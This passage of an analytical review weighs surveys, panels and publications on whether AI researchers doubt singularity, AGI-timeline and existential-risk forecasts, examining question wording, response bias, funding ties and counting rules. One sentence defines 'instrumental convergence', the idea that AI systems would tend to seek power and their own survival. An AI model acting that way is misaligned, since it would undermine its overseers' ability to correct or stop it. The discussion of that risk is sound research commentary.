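Nordmann's 2008 article and Grba's paper reject the singularity forecast as wrong. The Karlsruhe review can be grouped with them, although its target is existential risk rather than the singularity as such. Nordmann's 2007 article, the TESCREAL article and the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead object to the pursuit of superintelligence or the way people discuss it.

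Torres, probably the best-known academic critic of the movement behind these forecasts, rejects its values but clearly takes its central prediction seriously. Merging the two columns would hide that difference. Bareis and colleagues cite one of Torres's articles as an example of a warning that superintelligence could arrive suddenly. In a later article, published in 2025, Torres asked whether it would be so bad if superintelligence caused human extinction.

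These works are also less independent than their number suggests. Grba and the Karlsruhe team both rely on Torres. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the AGI paper with fifteen others, also co-edited the journal issue that contained the TESCREAL article, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The forecasters have the same problem because they share friends and funders.

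According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), most AI ethicists call concern about AGI a dangerous diversion from more pressing risks. Even if that's right, it only shows what they think people should work on. We would need to survey them to learn how many expect AGI to arrive, and when.

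## What do surveys of researchers show?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect machines to match people eventually, but they disagree by decades about when and are divided on whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. In one of the largest surveys, two questions about nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

### Two early polls

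Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom ran the first widely quoted survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They put the question to four separate groups:

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
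|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| People at two conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The overall median was 2040. People at the general AI conferences, who probably think general AI is achievable, gave 42% of the answers. But the median for the most cited researchers was only ten years later than theirs, so enthusiasts don't explain the whole result. About 4% of respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and about 16% said it would never reach 90%.

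Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon superintelligence would follow. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The most cited researchers gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%, which suggests they took superintelligence seriously but thought a sudden jump to it very unlikely.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought this survey gave the public a false impression. In March 2016 he polled the fellows of AAAI, a scientific society that awards the title for contributions to the field. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied (41%). He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI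 is a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. They were right, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can still be very worried about it. Etzioni's figures are also consistent with the survey he was criticizing. The most cited researchers in that survey expected human-level machines around 2050 and superintelligence some time later, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too.

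The 25% who said "never" are the largest share of eminent researchers known to have rejected superintelligence outright, but they were just 20 people, and they answered before there were language models anything like today's.

### What 2,778 authors expected

The most detailed evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted.

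The surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, when machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were asked when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

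| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance (2016 survey) | 2061 | 2138 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should be almost the same, yet the date for every occupation was at least 69 years later in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that people asked about full automation of occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made full automation seem harder. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

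The answer format also affected the results. For the "every task" question, half of the respondents gave the year when the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Defenders of the forecasts can therefore accurately cite this survey for human-level AI around 2040, and critics can accurately cite it for the twenty-second century, but neither date deserves much trust.

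The respondents were also poor at predicting which abilities would come first. They expected AI to take about 20 years longer to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics than to write a bestselling novel, but AI was solving famous open problems within three years of the survey. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated.

On the intelligence explosion, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to judge an argument:

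1. If AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI.
2. Within five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that the argument was broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A majority gave it an even chance or better. The question is a good test of the third claim, that self-improvement will run away, because the argument is conditional. Someone who thinks AI will never do most research can still agree that progress would accelerate if it did.

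Two further questions were about what would happen after machines could do every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%, close to what Müller and Bostrom found ten years earlier. The typical researcher seems to doubt the fastest scenarios, in which superintelligence follows human-level AI within a couple of years, but to expect it within a few decades.

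When asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the median estimate for such an outcome was 5%.

### Were the respondents typical?

People who worry about AI might be more willing to answer a survey about it. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and paying respondents $50 for about 16 minutes. They also tested for bias in several ways.

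First, they checked whether people quit after seeing the questions. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, having seen at most the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction.

The survey team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as authors in general. These differences probably had little effect on the main results, since people in universities and people in industry both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. Experience mattered slightly more. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of everyone.

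The best test of whether people already worried about AI skewed the results was how much thought respondents had given the subject. Only 10% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the method, adds that those who had thought about this little or very little also gave a median extinction risk of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that figure by themselves.

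The published appendix is unclear about how likely respondents who had thought more about the subject considered an extremely bad outcome. In one table, 71% of them gave it more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for people who had "thought more" was 5%. If both tables describe the same people, one of them must be wrong. The discrepancy matters because critics suspect that the people most interested in the subject are also the most alarmed.

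These tests are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, and they make a large bias less likely. But they compare the careers of respondents and other people, not their opinions, and at least one prominent researcher did not take part because of his opinion of the survey.

### Did the questions assume the answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

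Dietterich is right about the question on good and bad outcomes. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, and couldn't answer that such machines will never exist. But Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That question doesn't assume human-level machines, and the median answer was also 5%. Respondents could also write "never" in answer to the questions about dates. The researchers entered this as 100 million years and averaged it with the other answers, so readers can't tell from the published dates how many people wrote it.

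Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This criticism seems fair. Two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different events, and readers can't tell from their answers which argument for danger they find convincing.

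Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the chosen venues left out the main AI ethics conferences. Including them would probably have added people who consider talk of extinction a distraction. She also guessed that senior people would be less likely to respond, and the citation figures support this guess. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey that asks whether researchers worry about extinction. Other critics pointed to funding from effective altruists.

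The wording of a question can change survey answers dramatically. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), an online critique, gives an extreme example from a 2023 study by that institute. When people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they estimated it as one in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues, who discuss the same study, point out that the participants were college graduates, not experts. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but nobody seems to have tried the experiment on a large group of them.

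Two surveys from 2022 suggest that wording affects experts too. In one, 327 people responded from a target population of 6,323 researchers who publish on computational linguistics. Of those, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the other, 48% of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. The two groups worked in different parts of AI, which may explain some of the gap. But a person who puts the risk at 3% might well call it implausible in the first survey and add to the evidence for concern in the second.

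### The 76% who doubted scaling

Sceptics now often cite a survey that AAAI published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. There were 475 respondents, 67% of them from universities. In the survey, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The question was about reaching AGI through scaling alone, so the 76% are not necessarily a majority against AGI itself. A researcher who is 80% confident that someone will build AGI by 2035, but thinks there is a 30% chance that scaling alone would be enough, would be among the 76%. So would someone who thinks AGI is impossible, and readers can't tell from the published percentage how many respondents hold each view.

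The result is even weaker evidence about whether a singularity will happen. If current methods can produce an AI that is merely good at AI research, that AI might find the new approach needed beyond scaling. A respondent could therefore doubt that scaling is enough and still expect an intelligence explosion.

The survey is still good evidence against one common forecast, that bigger models and more data will be enough to reach AGI. The researchers who answered were mostly academics, and most of them thought this wouldn't work. The survey also helps explain why sceptics and forecasters can both claim to speak for the field, since a forecaster's claim that AGI is coming may be compatible with a professor's claim that language models won't reach it.

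### Inevitable, but not the main worry

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, to find out whether public debate about AI reflects what researchers think. The team suspected that it doesn't, and Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

A 2025 survey, probably this one, found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The remaining quarter took neither side. "Inevitable" is a strong word, so the 24% may include people who think AGI is likely but that governments could prevent it. The question also gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2300 could agree with the statement while rejecting the timeline in *AI 2027*.

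The UCL team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted thousands of answers by hand after trying automated methods. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% gave priority to existential risks.

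This 3% is a share of respondents and the 5% median from AI Impacts is a probability of extinction, so both can be right. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about deepfakes. Many of Grace's respondents probably did, since 86% of them thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open-ended question is better for learning what researchers have on their minds, but it can't show how many of them reject a forecast they didn't mention.

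The UCL survey is larger than Grace's but probably less representative. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and says the team excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires and didn't clearly explain how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but a 4% response rate is a serious weakness regardless.

In 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the arguments for catastrophic risk. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as power and their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

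Field's result may mean that some sceptics haven't read the arguments, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who find a subject silly don't read about it. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. An engineer who has never heard of "instrumental convergence" can still see that a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. Nor does the result apply to published critics such as Thorstad, who clearly knows the arguments he rejects.

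### Panels and polls since 2025

Ordinary surveys take years to publish. To get more current results, the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel every month or so. The panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), consists of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.

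*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, gives the latest estimates for AGI. The panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates assume that AI reaches this level this century, so they leave out any chance that it does so later or never. Dietterich's objection applies here too, but in this case the omission makes the experts look less sceptical about dates than they are.

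The panel's forecast of 2050 is later than the 2047 forecast from Grace's survey, even though the panel's forecast excludes physical work and AI improved enormously between the two. This may be partly because the panel's standard is demanding, since AI must beat the best tenth of professionals in every field. The median expert on the panel does not expect anything like AGI by 2030.

Researchers have also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one version of the set. The problems change over time, so the comparison isn't exact, but the institute thinks the median expert was substantially too cautious.

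Members of the LEAP panel predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best fitted AI progress. Their prediction was 23%, but the panel's first report appeared to present this as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. The two can differ. If every member expected progress to fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and so expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", the average prediction would be 23% even though nobody had put the chance of rapid progress at 23%. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, notes that the institute corrected its report after this criticism.

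METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the only poll that directly addressed how much automating AI research would speed up progress, and when. They questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Cunningham and colleagues report the result as an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Eighteen people are too few to generalize from, but even the specialists thought such an acceleration unlikely so soon.

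People who work on AI safety have much firmer views. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled leaders in that field, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their dates for powerful AI seem to be much closer together than those of Grace's respondents. This is probably partly because the organisers used a threshold of 90% where Grace's team wrote "every task", but the main reason is likely to be that they polled a small community whose members talk to each other. It would be a mistake to present their answers as the opinion of AI researchers, as it would be with answers from a workshop of sceptics.

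Last month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys used different questions, so the figures don't establish a trend, though concern may well have grown. Support for slowing AI also doesn't show that a researcher expects superintelligence, because someone who thinks it's a fantasy might still want a slowdown out of concern about unemployment or deepfakes.

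### How many reject each claim?

No survey has covered all five claims in the singularity forecasts with questions that match them closely. The available figures allow only rough answers:

1. *Machines can match human intelligence.* No major survey has asked whether this is possible in principle. In 2016, 25% of the AAAI fellows said that superintelligence would never come, and in 2025, 24% of researchers denied that AGI is inevitable. Both questions set a higher bar than possibility, so the share who think human-level machines impossible is probably well below a quarter.
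2. *They will do so soon.* If "soon" means by about 2030, the typical expert disagrees, since the medians for the most comparable questions are 2047 and 2050. The 76% in the AAAI survey doubted one route, and nobody should quote them as doubting the date.
3. *Self-improvement will then run away.* Somewhat less than half of Grace's respondents thought the argument for this unlikely to be correct. No large survey has asked about Thorstad's stricter version of the claim, or about whether returns to AI research are high enough to sustain it.
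4. *The economy and society will change fast.* The median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of human-level machines, and 80% within thirty. Most surveyed economists reject explosive growth, but no large survey has asked AI researchers about growth in the economy itself.
5. *The result may be catastrophic.* In 2022, 64% of computational linguists denied that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. In Grace's 2023 survey, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Many of them presumably gave it some chance, so they weren't rejecting "may".

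Almost all of these respondents work on AI or forecasting. Philosophers, historians and social scientists wrote much of the published criticism, but no survey of comparable size has covered researchers in those fields.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | When will there be a 50% chance of AI that can do most professions? | Median 2040 |
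| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 67.5% in more than 25 years, 25% never |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 327 researchers | about 5% | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% yes, 64% no |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | 15% | When could machines do every task? Every occupation? | 50% chance by 2047 and by 2116 |
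| Same survey | A random subset | 15% | Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | Median "about an even chance" |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 people, 67% academic | – | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2026 | More than 4,000 AI researchers | 4% | What worries you most about AI? | 3% prioritise existential risks |
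| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | – | Have you heard of instrumental convergence? | 21% yes |
| METR, 2025 | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | – | Will growth in effective compute triple by 2029? | 8–20% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel of experts and superforecasters | – | When will AI beat top professionals in all non-physical jobs, if it does so this century? | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
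| Survey reported by Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | – | Views on the pace of frontier AI | More than half favour slowing or stopping |

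## Why is it hard to count the critics?

Critics and forecasters are hard to count because the two groups overlap. They work at the same universities and companies, take money from some of the same funders and often accept some of each other's claims. Any total also depends on the definition of a critic and on guesses about people who ignore surveys or never publish on the subject.

### Professors, employees and funders

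Counting professors as critics and company staff as believers would misclassify several prominent people. Chalmers at New York University, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal are all professors who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Yann LeCun, who has ridiculed fears of an AI takeover, worked at Meta for over a decade while also a professor at New York University. Chollet wrote his essay against the intelligence explosion while working at Google, and has since co-founded a company that aims to build AGI.

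Some people work in academia and industry at the same time. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signers included Dawn Song of Meta, Anca Dragan of Google and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who have all also been professors at Berkeley or Harvard.

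The signatures don't show how many lab employees expect a runaway either. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that the world is racing towards an intelligence explosion. Another, Laura Weidinger of Google, argued only from the premise that AI may be as transformational as electricity, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of a normal technology. No one knows how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

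The main recent critique of Bostrom's argument, by Thorstad, came from an institute with the same affiliation as Bostrom's own. Thorstad first released it in 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied how to do as much good as possible. In its accounts, EV UK (2025), a charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes both that institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as affiliates with a similar mission that shared its Oxford offices. Both institutes have since closed.

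Much of the Oxford centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is a leading funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* lists grants from 2018, 2020 and 2021, and the foundation later made two more, for a total of about $12.8 million. It classed the 2018 grant as support for effective altruism and the last two as work on global catastrophic risks. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, explained the critique in plain language, and the institute posted his text on a forum for effective altruists.

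David Thorstad said in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that he came to this area of research mostly because it was a job. Effective altruists provided most of the money for that job, and he now holds a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley. In the published paper, he thanks Tom Davidson for comments on a draft. Davidson later co-wrote a full reply to the paper.

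All this is evidence that funders don't simply buy agreement. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has publicly offered money for critical work on its ideas. But he made the offer while telling a critic he was sorry they had had to worry about funding, so at least one person felt the pressure. And if believers pay for some of the best criticism, the number of published critics depends partly on what believers choose to fund.

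The people who measure opinion have similar ties. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded Grace and colleagues, who thank Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander (under his surname, Siskind), who both co-wrote *AI 2027*. Open Philanthropy (2025) announced a grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the standing panel of experts. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published the interview study *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). The study lists similar earlier projects by AI Impacts, Vael Gates and Rob Bensinger, which also came from people who take AI risk seriously.

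Sceptics have run polls too, as Etzioni did in response to Bostrom's. None of these ties shows that anyone distorted a result. Grace and colleagues have published their questions and anonymized answers, so a sceptic can redo the analysis. But each side asks the questions that interest it, in its own words.

### How separate are the camps?

Several researchers have studied AI safety as a community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Students can learn about the ideas in a university club, find a job through the community's career advisers, and keep reading its forums at work. Members then go on to work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

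*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses that study to warn about monoculture. People who read the same forums and rely on each other's reputations may share the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) makes the related complaint that safety fellowships, though effective at training junior researchers, reflect the field's narrow range of methods.

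Critics have networks too. Ahmed presented the research at CITP, the Princeton centre that Narayanan has led, and published it in the same journal issue as the TESCREAL article.

The safety community's publishing habits also distort any count of publications. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Much of their work appears on forums and organisations' websites, while philosophers who disagree with it are more likely to write for journals. A journal search will therefore tend to overstate the critics' share of the debate.

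Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics camps are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences and classified each author by the keywords in their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Very few people connect the two camps, and 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the links.

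The separation looks less complete in their own table of authors. Among people with at least two papers, 27% worked purely on safety, 22% purely on ethics and 51% on a mixture. What happened to the mixed half in the calculation? Roytburg and Miller report that safety authors collaborate within their camp 73.5% of the time and ethics authors 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, those figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

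(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

This matches their overall figure exactly, so their count includes no third group. They seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side.

Sorting researchers into safety and ethics camps doesn't separate critics of the singularity from believers either. A safety researcher may study how today's models fail and expect no intelligence explosion, while Torres, a fierce critic of the safety movement, takes superintelligence seriously. Sorting by employer doesn't work any better. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists organisations that represent work on AI safety, including university centres, charities, a government institute, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. Anyone who used that list to find believers would have wrongly counted LeCun while he worked at Meta.

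### Twenty-five interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how labs and universities differ. They interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The other nine were academics, including three professors and five PhD students.

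Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding tools to become collaborators and then to run whole research projects by themselves. Lab researchers mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there. Academics were more likely to think AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth.

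Academics and lab researchers don't divide neatly into critics and supporters of these forecasts. One professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One lab researcher objected to the idea that AI self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly start working, since he thought the change would be gradual.

How many of the 25 were critics? The answer could be sixteen, two, one or none:

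- Sixteen transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as shortages of computing power or data.
- Two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.
- All but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement, according to a different part of the same paper.
- Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the interviews, writes that the researchers don't disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible.

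The last statement is hard to reconcile with the two dismissals. The others may be answers to slightly different questions. Sixteen is probably too high a count of sceptics, because people can name an obstacle without thinking it will stop anything. For example, the paper quotes one lab researcher as describing a constraint, though he said he didn't necessarily see any limit except perhaps data.

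Field gives three explanations for the gap between labs and universities, all of which came from the participants:

- *Selection.* People who believe in the technology leave universities for the labs, which offer enormous salaries and research budgets.
- *Experience.* Lab researchers have watched their own models exceed expectations, and have seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong.
- *Hype.* Labs answer to investors, who reward big promises, while academics answer to reviewers.

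Participants also described pressure inside universities. A PhD student said anyone who raised these ideas risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said academics who don't criticize look as if they don't know enough. A lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, though he was describing workplaces other than his own.

The agreement inside labs is weak evidence if selection explains the gap, because the labs hired people who already agreed, but if experience explains it, lab researchers know something that academics don't. Hype seems the least likely explanation for what people said in these interviews, because they were anonymous and no investors were listening.

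Former lab employees could help distinguish the effect of experience from that of incentives, because they have worked in a lab but have less reason to promote its product. The four in this study had mixed views about how clear the path is, but four people are too few to settle the question. A better test would be to ask researchers for their forecasts before they join a lab and again two years later.

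The sample also includes many academics who work on AI, and they are probably less sceptical than academics in general. MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains AI safety researchers, funded the study and, according to Into AI Safety, has itself received Open Philanthropy money. Ten participants came through contacts made at MATS or through other participants' recommendations. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight came from conference workshops, one of which was about models that improve themselves without human supervision.

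Field and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking for published critics and asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them. They also make no claim about what AI researchers as a whole believe. But one person developed the interview categories, and Anthropic's AI model Claude then sorted participants' positions for the charts, including their views on what labs such as Anthropic would do. Nobody checked how often a second human reader would have agreed.

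### One reading list, several totals

The same problem arises with published work. Thorstad sorts earlier sceptics into two groups. Chris Nunn, Francis Heylighen and Jesse Prinz doubt that general intelligence is a clear concept or that it applies here. Hubert Dreyfus, Lucas, Plotnitsky, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will reach human-level intelligence soon. That makes seven works by eight authors. An earlier passage in Thorstad's paper gives the same list without Heylighen, which would make six works by seven authors.

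He cites four more works for related doubts. Modis warns against extending growth curves, Horvitz and Selman reported their panel's scepticism, and Nordhaus found that an economic singularity was not near. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that emulating a human brain is a promising route to superintelligence. The number of sceptics on this one reading list depends on what one asks of them:

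| Rule for counting someone as a sceptic | Works | Authors | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that machines can ever match people | 2 | 3 | Lucas; Landgrebe and Smith |
| Doubts runaway growth in machine intelligence | 2 | 3 | Modis; Horvitz and Selman |
| Expresses any of these doubts, in a work published since 2020 | 3 | 4 | Landgrebe and Smith; Nordhaus; Mandelbaum |
| Belongs to either of Thorstad's two groups | 7 | 8 | Nunn; Heylighen; Prinz; Dreyfus; Lucas; Plotnitsky; Landgrebe and Smith |
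| Expresses any of these doubts | 11 | 13 | Everyone above |

No author appears in both of the top two rows. Thorstad disputes the growth claim, so the eight people in his two groups are not really his allies. All eight could be wrong without affecting his argument. Counting the whole AAAI panel instead of its two chairs would add more than twenty names. Dreyfus and Lucas have died, so they belong in a history of the debate but not in an estimate of what scholars think now.

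The number of defenders depends just as much on the counting rule. Thorstad says that philosophers such as Chalmers and Bostrom have defended the hypothesis at length, and that Good, Ray Solomonoff and Russell have made similar defences. He also cites Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel as advocates or popularizers. From this same bibliography, a loose rule for sceptics and a strict one for defenders gives the sceptics a majority of 13 to 2. Counting defenders loosely, and counting only people who dispute runaway growth as sceptics, gives the defenders a majority of 10 to 3.

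### If believers answer more often

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing authors by hand, but they rely on whoever replies. Suppose a field has 600 sceptics and 300 believers, and believers find surveys about AI's future more interesting. If 20% of the believers and 10% of the sceptics answer, the survey gets 60 replies from each side. The field then looks evenly split, although two thirds of it is sceptical.

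Sceptics could equally be overrepresented. If they are twice as likely to answer, perhaps because the hype annoys them, an even split among respondents means only one third of the field is sceptical.

In general, let p be the share of sceptics among the replies and k the number of times more likely a believer is to reply than a sceptic. Then

true share of sceptics = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

Here is what this does to some real results, if "sceptic" means anyone who gave the sceptical answer:

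| Sceptical answer | Share of replies | True share if believers are twice as likely to reply | True share if sceptics are twice as likely to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed recursive self-improvement (2 of 25 interviewees) | 8% | 15% | 4% |
| Superintelligence will never come (AAAI fellows, 2016) | 25% | 40% | 14% |
| A hypothetical even split | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025) | 76% | 86% | 61% |

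A moderate response bias can reverse a close result but not a lopsided one. The 76% would remain a majority unless doubters were more than three times as likely to reply. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and for even half of them to be people who dismiss self-improvement, the others must have been 11.5 times as likely to accept an interview. That would mean 2 of 91 dismissers agreed, compared with 23 of 91 others. The difference is large but not absurd, since people who think a subject is nonsense have little reason to spend an hour on it.

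The overall response rate doesn't show whether believers or sceptics were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues had replies from 15% of the people they reached. If those replies were evenly split, 22.5% of believers and 11.25% of sceptics might have replied, or the reverse. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, sceptics could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of the people invited. The extremes are implausible, but any narrower range rests on judgment rather than data.

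There are reasons to expect survey bias in both directions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If interest makes people both more worried and more willing to answer, surveys exaggerate concern. The invitations also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what the new one would cover.

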